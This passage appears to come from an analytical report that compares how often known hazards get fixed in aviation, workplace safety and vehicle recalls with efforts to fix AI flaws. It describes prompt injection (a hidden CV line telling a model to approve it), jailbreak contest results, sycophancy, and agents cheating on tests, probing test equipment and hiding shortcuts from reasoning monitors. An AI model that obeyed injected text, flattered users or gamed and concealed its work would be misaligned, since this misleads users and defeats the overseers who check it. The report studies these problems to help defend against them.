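This is a strong argument against withdrawing existing models, but neither Amodei nor Christiano proposes that. If companies kept today's models in service and delayed the next ones, engineers would have longer to learn from each generation before it was replaced. The benefit would shrink as the pause went on, because some flaws appear only in more capable systems. At some point researchers would again be studying models too limited to show them much about more capable ones, and nobody knows how to predict when that would happen.

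## How often known hazards are fixed in other industries

Some agencies have counted how often known hazards are fixed in older industries. The best American records cover vehicle recalls, workplace safety rules and recommendations made after transport accidents. In all three, institutions usually fix a known hazard eventually, which is a better record than disaster case studies might suggest. But they often take years, and they leave a sizeable minority (well over 5%) unfixed.

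### Transport accident recommendations

The longest record comes from the NTSB (2019), which reported that it had issued more than 14,900 recommendations since 1967 and that recipients act favourably on more than 80% of them on average. About 1,200 are open at any time, and the board did not say whether the 80% figure includes them.

Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, followed all 187 aviation recommendations that the board issued from 2015 to 2019. By 31 January 2025, the board had closed 80 of them (43%) as acceptable and 29 (16%) as unacceptable. It had closed nine for other reasons, such as the recipient no longer existing. The remaining 69 (37%) were still open after more than five years.

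Excluding the nine special cases, the final success rate will be between 45%, if every open case fails, and 84%, if every one succeeds. To reach 80%, recipients would have to complete 63 of the 69 open cases. The board was satisfied with progress on 55 of them, which suggests a final rate of about 76%. The board's long-run claim is therefore plausible for recent aviation cases, but only over many years.

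A third of the closed cases took 958 days or less, and another third took 959 to 1,766 days. If each open case counts as "at least five years", the median for all 187 cases is more than 1,766 days (nearly five years). But closure dates can exaggerate the delay. In 2018 the board urged the FAA, the aviation regulator, to ban open-door flights with harnesses that passengers could not quickly release. The FAA did so three days later, but the board took 129 days to close the case.

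The NTSB can also close a recommendation as acceptable whether or not any company has changed its practices. Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists as a success a recommendation that the pipeline regulator publish a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems. The regulator published one in March 2025, which fully met the recommendation.

The share of recommendations closed as acceptable differs by recipient. In 2025 the board closed 15 recommendations to the FAA, nine of them (60%) as acceptable. For all federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard together, it closed 36 out of 43 (84%) as acceptable. For everyone else, including manufacturers, transport companies and states, the share was 77 out of 82 (94%). These are small numbers from a single year, and they leave out stalled cases. At the end of 2025, the board was still waiting for an acceptable response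 to 197 recommendations to the federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard, 60 of them to the FAA.

The FAA's longer record is better than its 2025 figure. Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, in *Up in the Air*, analysed the 1,396 aviation recommendations that the board had sent it since 2000. The board had closed nearly 25% as unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash. Fifteen others had been open for more than a decade. One recommendation from 2016 would require flight data recorders and monitoring on all charter and other for-hire flights. At least 19 people have died in later crashes that led the board to repeat it, including the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant. (A recorder might not have saved them, since its main use is to reveal bad habits and faults before or after a crash.)

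The FAA told Featherston and colleagues that it agrees with the vast majority of the board's recommendations. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the agency, said the board can recommend whatever it likes, but the FAA must weigh the costs and benefits of a new rule. So when the board closes a recommendation as unacceptable, the FAA may have neglected a hazard, or the remedy may have cost more than it was worth. Sometimes the FAA does part of what the board asked. In 2006, 49 people died in a crash in Kentucky after the pilots took off from the wrong runway. The FAA then required safeguards for airlines but not for other for-hire flights, so the board closed two of its 11 recommendations as unacceptable.

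Some problems exposed by an accident are also fixed much faster than others. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March, and it says the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. Its final report, in January 2026, made 50 recommendations. Six months later, WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026) quoted the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps". By then the FAA and the Army had agreed to close a helicopter route near the airport.

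### Workplace safety rules and the effect of deadlines

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes binding safety rules for most American workplaces. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the 58 significant rules OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010 took an average of seven years and nine months. The slowest, on scaffolds in construction, took 19 years, and GAO's timelines show 16 rules that took more than ten.

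GAO counted a rule as finished when OSHA published it, whether or not employers then obeyed it. There is some evidence that the rules work. One, which took more than 12 years to write, requires employers to lock heavy machinery so that nobody can switch it on during cleaning. OSHA credited it with a 55% fall in machinery deaths at ten steel companies between 1990 and 1997.

The average understates the true delays because it excludes rules that OSHA had not finished by 2010, and because GAO usually counted from when OSHA first announced its work, not from when somebody identified the hazard. Officials told GAO that they had been working on silica, a dust that damages the lungs, since 1997. In 2012, a witness told the Senate HELP Committee that the process began in 1974, when OSHA received a recommendation for a lower limit. The witness expected the rule to take 41 years in all and, using OSHA's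 figure of 60 preventable deaths a year, estimated that the delay would lead to nearly 2,500 deaths. OSHA issued the rule in 2016.

Courts have blocked some of the rules that OSHA issued quickly. The fastest of the 58 rules took 15 months and set or tightened exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants. A federal court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk. OSHA can also issue emergency rules that take effect immediately and last six months. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or overturned at least part of five of them. It had issued no more by 2012.

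Congress or the courts had set deadlines for nine of the 58 rules. OSHA finished those nine in 55 months on average, and GAO's figures imply about 100 months for the other 49. *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*, the law firm Littler's account of the 2012 hearing, reports that some witnesses wanted Congress to impose deadlines more widely. Senator Mike Enzi replied that the timing of rules was best left to scientific experts.

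The gap of 45 months suggests that deadlines help, but the nine rules also had other advantages. Congress exempted OSHA from some of its usual procedures for at least three of them. For example, a law on needle injuries gave OSHA six months to revise a rule and let it skip the normal process, and OSHA had already begun the work. Congress may also tend to set deadlines for rules that are nearly ready or have broad support. Six of the nine were health rules, which OSHA generally finished sooner than safety rules, but based on GAO's averages for the two types, this would account for only about eight of the 45 months.

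Deadlines may also slow down other work. Officials at the separate mine safety agency told GAO that legal deadlines make priorities clear but sometimes force staff to set other issues aside. If the same happened at OSHA, the nine rules with deadlines were finished sooner partly because work on the other 49 was delayed, and a deadline for every rule would not cut the average time in half.

A late deadline may still determine whether a rule is issued at all. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, says in *Why OSHA Can't Regulate* that OSHA completed only one health rule under President George W. Bush, and only because a court had set a deadline. GAO's timelines also show a single health rule from those years, a limit on hexavalent chromium exposure that took 12.6 years.

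Comparing agencies is difficult for the same reason as comparing rules. According to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, OSHA takes 50% longer to set a standard than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does. The EPA may be faster because it has legal deadlines for rules on hazardous air pollutants, or because it doesn't have to prove that each pollutant on its list endangers health.

Counting rules also misses hazards that companies fix without a rule. In the 2000s investigators linked diacetyl, a butter flavouring, to severe lung disease among workers in microwave popcorn factories. Manufacturers improved ventilation, used less diacetyl and switched to other ingredients. OSHA decided against an emergency rule partly because manufacturers had responded quickly. Its officials later found evidence that other flavouring ingredients might also be harmful, so switching ingredients may have only partly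 fixed the problem.

### Vehicle recalls

When a manufacturer recalls a car, it must offer a free repair, but the owner usually has to bring the car in. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, tracks how many owners do. Its *Report to Congress on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2021) covers 1,526 recalls issued from 2014 to 2018. By the fifth quarterly report after the repair became available, manufacturers had dealt with 59.8% of the vehicles, repairing most of these and finding on inspection that some needed no repair.

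The completion rate was 68.6% for recalls issued in 2018, the last year in the series. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024) rounds this to 69%, which readers could easily mistake for later progress on the same cars. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average of 65.8% for recalls that began between 2012 and 2022.

Vehicle age affects recall completion rates more than any other factor NHTSA has measured. In the 2014–2018 data, the completion rate was 79% for recalls whose oldest vehicles were up to three years old, 62% for those aged four to nine years, and 45% for those aged ten or more. When Toyota recalled Camrys in 2013, it repaired 88% of the 2013 model but only 37% of the 2003 model. Owners of new cars go back to the dealer for routine service, while older cars change hands and manufacturers lose track of who owns them. One manufacturer found that about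 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not be receiving its letters.

These rates somewhat overstate the share of recalled cars that manufacturers repair, because the calculation leaves out cars that they report as scrapped, stolen, exported or otherwise unreachable. If a manufacturer recalls 100 cars, repairs 42 and reports 30 as unreachable, its completion rate is 42 out of 70, or 60%. In the Takata recalls, manufacturers classified up to 30% of the vehicles as unreachable, and NHTSA says it cannot independently verify such numbers.

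#### The Takata airbags

The Japanese company Takata made airbag inflators that could explode in a crash and spray metal fragments into the car. The recalls began in 2008 and became the largest in car industry history, covering about 100 million inflators in cars from 19 major carmakers. By July 2018 the defect had killed at least 23 people worldwide, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Agency Faulted for Delayed Action on Auto, Airbag Recalls* (2018). By then, carmakers had repaired about 21 million of the 50 million defective inflators in the United States, or 42%, although many of the recalls were only a few years old.

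Several steps in the Takata recalls failed. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA had been slow to investigate complaints, which may have delayed the expansion of the recalls, and had done little about low repair rates between 2008 and 2015. NHTSA replied that the audit might give the public misconceptions about its oversight. There were also not enough replacement parts. Subaru's 2015 recalls had a completion rate of 29% overall, but 85% excluding the Takata recalls.

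Many owners also misunderstood the danger. In interviews, some thought the airbag might merely fail to inflate or that a seat belt would protect them. In a 2018 survey, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting a recall repair.

Under a legal settlement in November 2015, NHTSA gained an independent monitor for the recalls. It also directed scarce parts to the most dangerous cars first, based on their age and exposure to heat and humidity. Carmakers tried other ways to reach owners, and NHTSA's 2026 study describes large gains. Letters from state vehicle agencies produced two to three times as many repairs as the manufacturers' notices alone. E-mails to toll-road customers in Virginia were eight to ten times as effective as other methods. Repair rates also rose when technicians came to owners' homes.

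Australia went further and temporarily refused to register unrepaired cars, and it reached a completion rate of 99.9%. NHTSA cannot force American owners to repair their cars, and it warns that a registration ban would fall hardest on poorer households, which tend to own older cars and may depend on a single one. Australia's result shows that a very high rate is possible even when millions of people have to act, if a government is willing to impose that burden.

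In January 2024, GAO recommended that NHTSA do more to gather lessons from such efforts and regularly study what affects repair rates. NHTSA agreed to both recommendations, but both were still open two years later.

### The records compared

The rows below measure different things, so a higher percentage in one industry does not prove that it is better at fixing hazards.

| Series and source | Period | Denominator | What counts as fixed | Result |
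|---|---|---|---|---|
| All transport recommendations (NTSB) | 1967–2019 | More than 14,900 recommendations; treatment of open cases not stated | Favourable action by the recipient | More than 80% |
| Aviation recommendations (Roggow) | Issued 2015–2019, status in January 2025 | 187 recommendations | The board closes the file as acceptable | 43%, with 37% still open |
| Recommendations to the FAA (Featherston and colleagues) | Since 2000 | 1,396 recommendations | Not measured; the series counts failures | Nearly 25% closed as unacceptable or replaced |
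| Workplace safety rules (GAO) | 1981–2010 | 58 completed rules | OSHA publishes the final rule | 7 years 9 months on average |
| Workplace rules with a legal deadline (GAO) | 1981–2010 | 9 of the 58 | The same | 4 years 7 months on average |
| Vehicle recalls (NHTSA) | 2014–2018 | Vehicles in 1,526 recalls, minus those out of reach | Repair or inspection by the fifth quarter | 59.8% |
| Vehicle recalls (NHTSA) | 2012–2022 | Vehicles in recalls with at least five quarters of reports | Repair | 65.8% |
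| Takata, United States (Insurance Journal) | To March 2018 | About 50 million inflators | Repair | 42% |
| Takata, Australia (NHTSA) | To March 2021 | Affected vehicles | Completion of the recall | 99.9% |

### What goes with success

Fixes seem to succeed more often when few people have to act. A manufacturer that receives an NTSB recommendation can often carry it out alone, whereas a recall depends on thousands or millions of owners. Medicine has a similar problem because each doctor has to adopt a new treatment. GAO notes that carmakers can now repair a growing number of recalled vehicles by sending them new software, so owners don't have to take them in. AI developers can likewise update hosted models themselves, but to correct a downloaded model they would have to find the people who have copies, much as carmakers have to find the owners of ten-year-old cars.

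The effect of the number of people involved is hard to separate from the effect of their motives. Owners of new cars have a warranty, a familiar dealer and a more valuable car to look after, so they might respond better regardless of how many of them there are. The FAA is a single organisation, yet it had the lowest acceptance rate in the 2025 figures. Many of the recommendations it receives are to write a rule for a whole industry, so hundreds of companies would bear the cost and may object.

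A concrete remedy that is easy to check probably helps too. Among the aviation recommendations that Roggow studied, the board closed 21 about how people interact with equipment as acceptable and four as unacceptable, a success rate of 84%. For recommendations about training, the figures were 16 and ten, or 62%. An inspector can more easily check whether a manufacturer has changed a switch than whether pilots have learned a lesson. However, the numbers are small, so the difference could be chance, and some recommendations belong to both groups. Recommendations to manufacturers also tended to concern equipment, so part of the difference may come from who received them.

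Cheap remedies should have an advantage, and the FAA's three-day ban on unsafe harnesses fits that expectation. Featherston and colleagues found the word "cost" in the correspondence on 90 recommendations to which the FAA's response was unacceptable, and explicit mentions of cost-benefit analysis in at least 29. They did not report the same count for accepted recommendations. If cost comes up just as often in those letters, the 90 cases provide little evidence about why the FAA refused. Price is also not the only burden a remedy can impose, since many owners don't get recall repairs even though they are free.

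Independent tracking is the hardest condition to test, because untracked hazards have no published repair rates. Every series in the table comes from a field where an agency tracks repairs. If tracking makes repair more likely, these figures overstate how often hazards are fixed in industries without it, including most of AI. The Takata monitor appears to have helped, but its effect is hard to isolate because it was introduced alongside a legal settlement, a priority system for parts, heavy publicity and better ways of contacting owners.

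Tracking also seems insufficient without some power to compel fixes. The Transportation Department has a legal deadline for answering the NTSB, but that deadline does not apply to the repair itself. Everyone involved knows about the 197 federal cases without an acceptable response.

The best evidence on causes comes from the Takata trials, because they compared ways of contacting owners about the same defect. Even these results may exaggerate the benefit, since a driver with a toll account and a working e-mail address is probably easier to persuade than the average owner of an old car. In another programme, four states notified owners of 9.5 million unrepaired recalls, and owners had nearly 2 million of the repairs done. Some would have done so anyway, and NHTSA does not estimate how many.

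NHTSA acknowledges that few rigorous studies examine what makes owners act on recalls. Randomly choosing which owners receive a state letter would be a cheap way to test whether the letters prompt them to act. Legal deadlines are much harder to study this way because Congress is unlikely to assign them at random.

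## Whether flaws in AI models can be fixed once they are found

AI developers often have no reliable fix for a flaw they have found. By contrast, car dealers can usually repair a recalled car if the owner brings it in, though many owners ignore recall letters. AI developers can retrain a model, put filters around it or restrict what it can do, but they then have to work out whether the flaw is gone, has shrunk or has only stopped showing up in tests. The last of these is an *apparent fix*, a change that improves a measurement without lowering the underlying risk.

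Developers have worked for several years to fix prompt injection, jailbreaks, and bad behaviors that models learn in training, such as flattery and cheating. All of these problems remain, but some have shrunk much more than others.

### Why prompt injection has no clean remedy

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In the post, David C, a technical director at the agency, calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older database flaw. Security researchers named prompt injection in 2022, and many engineers took it for a new version of SQL injection and expected a similar remedy.

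SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a form on the pharmacy's website asks for a customer's surname and inserts the answer, unchanged, into a command that looks up an order. If a visitor types SQL instead of a name, it becomes part of the command, and the database may run it. This one form could expose every record the pharmacy holds.

The remedy is a *parameterised query*. The program sends the database a command with a gap for the surname, and the database determines what the command will do. The program then supplies the surname separately. Whatever fills the gap can't change the command, so if a visitor types SQL, the database only searches for a customer with that text as their surname. This stops attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on recognising them.

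A language model has no such gap, because it reads the operator's instructions, the user's question and the text of a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. David C describes a recruitment system that uses a model to score job applications. If a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model may do so. Developers can train a model to give its operator priority, and they can put labels around outside text. Both measures help, but the labels are just more text in the sequence, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow them.

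Mixing instructions with data is also part of what makes these models useful. When a user asks an agent to fill in a form according to the attached notes, the agent should follow instructions that somebody else wrote. Whether a sentence counts as a command then depends on what it means and what the user wanted, so no simple rule about where the text came from can settle it.

David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. OpenAI reached a similar view in a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser, describing the problem as unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains part of the reason. The most effective attacks now resemble confidence tricks played on office staff, so a filter would have to recognise a lie, often without the necessary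 context. One such attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked half the time in testing.

These forecasts are about the current kind of model and are not proofs. Someone may yet design a model that keeps commands separate from data. OpenAI also expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist such tricks better than a person does, which could make the flaw small without eliminating it. Even a complete fix wouldn't end the problem quickly. Security experts described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of break-ins.

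### Limiting the damage

If an agent will sometimes obey the wrong person, its operator can at least limit what that person gains. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special powers that an outsider can trick into misusing them. David C recommends ordinary software limits on what the system can do, and cites a rule from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads something from a given person, its powers should drop to that person's. For example, an agent reading e-mail from strangers should have no access to tools that a stranger couldn't use.

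OpenAI reasons the same way about a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds. The employer expects that customers will sometimes fool the worker, so other systems cap the refunds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of attempts to trick an AI agent succeed and that the cap is $50. A thousand attempts then cost the company at most about $1,000:

1,000 × 0.02 × $50 = $1,000

Without the cap, a single success might empty the account. The model has the same flaw either way, but the cap makes the hazard far smaller. Financial harm is easy to limit, however, because a company can decide how much it can tolerate losing. The pharmacy could not cap the harm from one leaked medical record in the same way.

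To prevent leaks, OpenAI uses Safe Url, which detects when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It either blocks the transmission or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation. Asking for confirmation leaves the decision to users, who may well stop reading these requests if they see many of them.

David C credits a more ambitious design to Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich. In this design, the model plans its actions from the user's request alone, before it sees any outside text, and ordinary software then controls where each piece of data may go. This recovers some of the separation that a parameterised query provides. The design suits tasks whose steps are clear in advance, but an agent that must handle whatever is in an inbox cannot plan much before reading it.

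### How far prompt injection has fallen

Much of the public measurement comes from Gray Swan, a security company that pays people to attack AI models in open contests. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes one contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

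Rates per attempt look reassuring until one remembers that attackers can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, in which a single strong attack got through Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and 100 attempts 63%. If every attempt had been an independent 4.7% chance, 100 of them would almost always have worked:

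1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 0.99

The gap between 63% and 99% suggests that nearly every attack in the set fails in some situations, while in others attacks succeed quickly. The usual calculation for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt is independent, so it probably overstates how strong a persistent attacker is. An operator might also gain a lot by identifying the most vulnerable situations.

Some newer models do better. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives Gray Swan's December 2026 figures for the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. The lowest were 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's Claude models close behind. Openly released models did much worse, at 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The attacks differ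 from those used on Opus 4.5, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a drop from 33.6% in ten attempts to 2.3% in 15 is probably too large to be explained by the different tests alone.

Safeguards outside the model can matter as much as the model itself. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards cut the hijacking rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 31% to 0.5%.

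The same article shows that progress can reverse. OpenAI's published score for resisting known attacks through connectors, the links between its models and outside services, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, successful attacks rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. Anthropic also disclosed that its newer model did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding tests. A developer has to repair the flaw again in each new model, at least in part, and measure it again to know whether the repair worked.

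Some defences' good scores are misleading, because success against existing attacks is weak evidence of success against new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked a dozen published defences, most of which had reported that attacks succeeded close to 0% of the time. Attacks adapted to each defence got through most of them more than 90% of the time.

A defence can also do well on security tests by discarding information. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecFid* that a model can avoid obeying a planted instruction by treating it as ordinary text or by leaving it out. Standard security tests count both as successes. Suppose the pharmacy's system summarises doctors' letters, and one letter contains the sentence "stop the blue tablets at once". If the system drops that sentence because it resembles an injected command, it passes the security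 test, but the patient may keep taking the tablets.

### Safeguards against misuse

Users found jailbreaks for ChatGPT soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022. Developers have since trained models to refuse dangerous requests, added filters that check both questions and answers, and suspended users who repeatedly attempt jailbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor regard refusal training as inherently brittle.

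The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has some of the best evidence on whether safeguards as a whole are improving. Its Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of tests of leading systems, and it shares its findings with developers, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI found that the effort needed to defeat safeguards rose roughly 40-fold between model generations. Its testers could still defeat the safeguards on every system they tried, and protection varied by company.

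A 40-fold rise in effort turns 15 minutes of skilled work into ten hours. This would deter most people acting on impulse, and it gives the developer far more time to notice a suspicious account. But a patient group with expert help can put in ten hours. The work may also need doing only once, because whoever finds a jailbreak can share it, and others can use it until the developer blocks it. The value of the 40-fold rise therefore depends partly on how quickly developers learn of new jailbreaks and respond.

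GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that the agency's covert testers got past the safeguards of all four widely used AI platforms they tried.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, also shows both progress and remaining weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed to block 1.4% of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon failed to block 5.7%. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan also found that such protection weakens under sustained pressure.

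In Gray Swan's contest that November, 4,508 volunteers sent 5.7 million messages to try to defeat the models' safeguards, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. Only 1,179 participants had any success, so about three in four failed completely. Safeguards seem to be much better at stopping the average attacker than at stopping the best ones.

Whether that is good enough depends on the misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about brittleness is strongest for fraud, where a harmful request can look just like an innocent one. It is weaker for chemical weapons, because few innocent people need detailed help with them, so the request itself suggests harmful intent. Safeguards can probably work better there. But a single successful attack could also do far more damage, so a failure rate that would be excellent for spam may be unacceptable for weapons.

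For downloaded models, whose users can strip out the safeguards, even the partial fix is optional.

### Sycophancy, from research finding to withdrawn update

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic measured it in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* by giving models descriptions of imaginary users and asking questions on which those users had opinions. Larger models more often gave the answer the user would like. Training models on human ratings, a common method, did not remove the tendency and may have encouraged it.

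A year later, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found the same behaviour in five leading AI assistants and looked for the cause. They examined the ratings that developers use in training, in which people choose the better of two answers. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and people sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Training a model to win such comparisons therefore also trains it, to some extent, to flatter.

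*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei et al., 2023) reported that models repeated users' opinions less often after extra training on artificial examples in which the truth of a claim was unrelated to the user's opinion. So by the end of 2023, developers had a description of the flaw, a plausible cause and at least a partial fix.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised poor ideas and reinforced their anger or doubts, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include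 one for sycophancy, although Perez and colleagues had published a way to measure it more than two years earlier.

The withdrawal quickly and fully reversed the update by giving users the previous version back, but that version was also sycophantic, to a lesser degree. The underlying cause also remains, because companies want people to enjoy talking to their models. The experiment with warm-sounding models that Bengio and colleagues describe shows that pursuing this goal can make them less accurate.

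Sycophancy now has a regular public test. In November 2026, Gray Swan recorded a sycophancy rate of 17.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. This figure doesn't show how much sycophancy has changed since 2022, because the early studies used different questions and different models. A good score is also harder to define than for jailbreaks, since users are often right and a model should then agree with them. Because a model that contradicted everyone would pass a crude test, a better test puts the same question twice, with the user leaning towards opposite answers, and checks whether the model's answer changes.

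### Cheating, and a penalty that hid it

Developers also train models using software that checks the results of a task, such as whether a program passes its tests. A model can learn to satisfy the checker without doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-known case.

AISI looked for similar behaviour in tests of hacking skill, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. With that many runs, differences of a point or two could easily be chance, so these successive OpenAI models show no clear improvement on this test.

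The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models on 23 security tasks. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. Models also searched the web for answers less and probed the testing equipment more, so a monitor that checked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

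Asking a model afterwards whether it tried to cheat doesn't give a conclusive answer. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some seem to have thought the shortcut was allowed.

The reasoning that many models write out before they act is better evidence. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit written rationale. A monitor that reads this reasoning can catch a lot of cheating, as long as the reasoning still reflects what the model does.

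A developer can easily make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google's engineers penalized the model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed these unmentioned shortcuts.

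The penalty partly taught the model to stop writing about what it did, which made its written reasoning a less reliable way for engineers to check the fix. If Google had tracked only the shortcuts the model openly discussed, it would have recorded a large success. Google cites this episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. One training run is not enough to tell how often this happens, but the mechanism is simple enough that other developers could make the same mistake without noticing.

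Even accurate detection may not be enough to stop cheating when many agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

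The experiments relied on agents sharing a record of one another's attempts, so companies could probably reduce the spread of cheats by removing rejected ones from that record. If a company only marks them as rejected, it has closed the case in the sense of the pharmacy's complaint file, but the next agent will still read them.

### Whether the best results spread

Gray Swan's tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks such as freeing up storage space. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. Faisal gives the most complete breakdown.

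| Model or group | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four openly released models | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal's margin of error puts Claude Opus 5.5 anywhere between 1.2% and 7.8%, so the order of neighbouring models means little, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. A low rate might also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test, although Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

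Taken at face value, the top results show that a developer can reduce cheating on everyday tasks to about one run in a hundred, and that other developers have not done so. Improvement does not reach all of a company's products at once, since cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

Judging whether the laggards are catching up requires results from more than one date, and these exist for prompt injection. In Gray Swan's contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable of the 13 models and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was the most robust. By December 2026 Google's newest models had the best scores in the tracker, so at least one large company has gone from last to first on a known flaw within a few model generations. Openly released models were at the bottom of the same table, which suggests that the improvement doesn't spread to everyone by itself.

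One reason may be that developers have little to copy from one another. Any programmer can read how a parameterised query works and use it the same afternoon. When a model rarely cheats, this is the result of training data and methods that its developer mostly keeps secret, and a rival would have to reproduce them on a different model. When the FAA found a remedy for the Otter's clamp nut, it could describe the part and order every operator to install it. No regulator could yet write such an order for reward hacking, beyond requiring a low score on a test. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that public scores will make companies compete on safety, which would work best if customers consider safety when choosing models.

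### Full, partial and apparent fixes

No known change to a model fully fixes any of these flaws. The only full fixes so far are withdrawing the model or taking away a power it could misuse.

| Problem | Measure | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|
| An injected command to use a powerful tool | Remove the agent's access to the tool | Full for that action, though the model can still be fooled |
| Prompt injection in general | Training, labels on outside text, monitoring | Partial; at best about a 2% chance of a break in 15 attacks |
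| Prompt injection | Dropping any text that resembles a command | Apparent, if the user needed the text |
| Misuse of a hosted model | Refusal training, filters, account checks | Partial; far more effort to defeat, but testers still succeed |
| Misuse of a downloaded model | The same | Partial for honest users, none against someone who removes it |
| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | Withdrawal | Full for the update |
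| Sycophancy in general | Changed training data, tests before release | Partial, by an unknown amount |
| Cheating by agents | Better training, explicit instructions | Partial; close to full on one test for the best models |
| Cheating by agents | Penalising what the model writes about it | Apparent |

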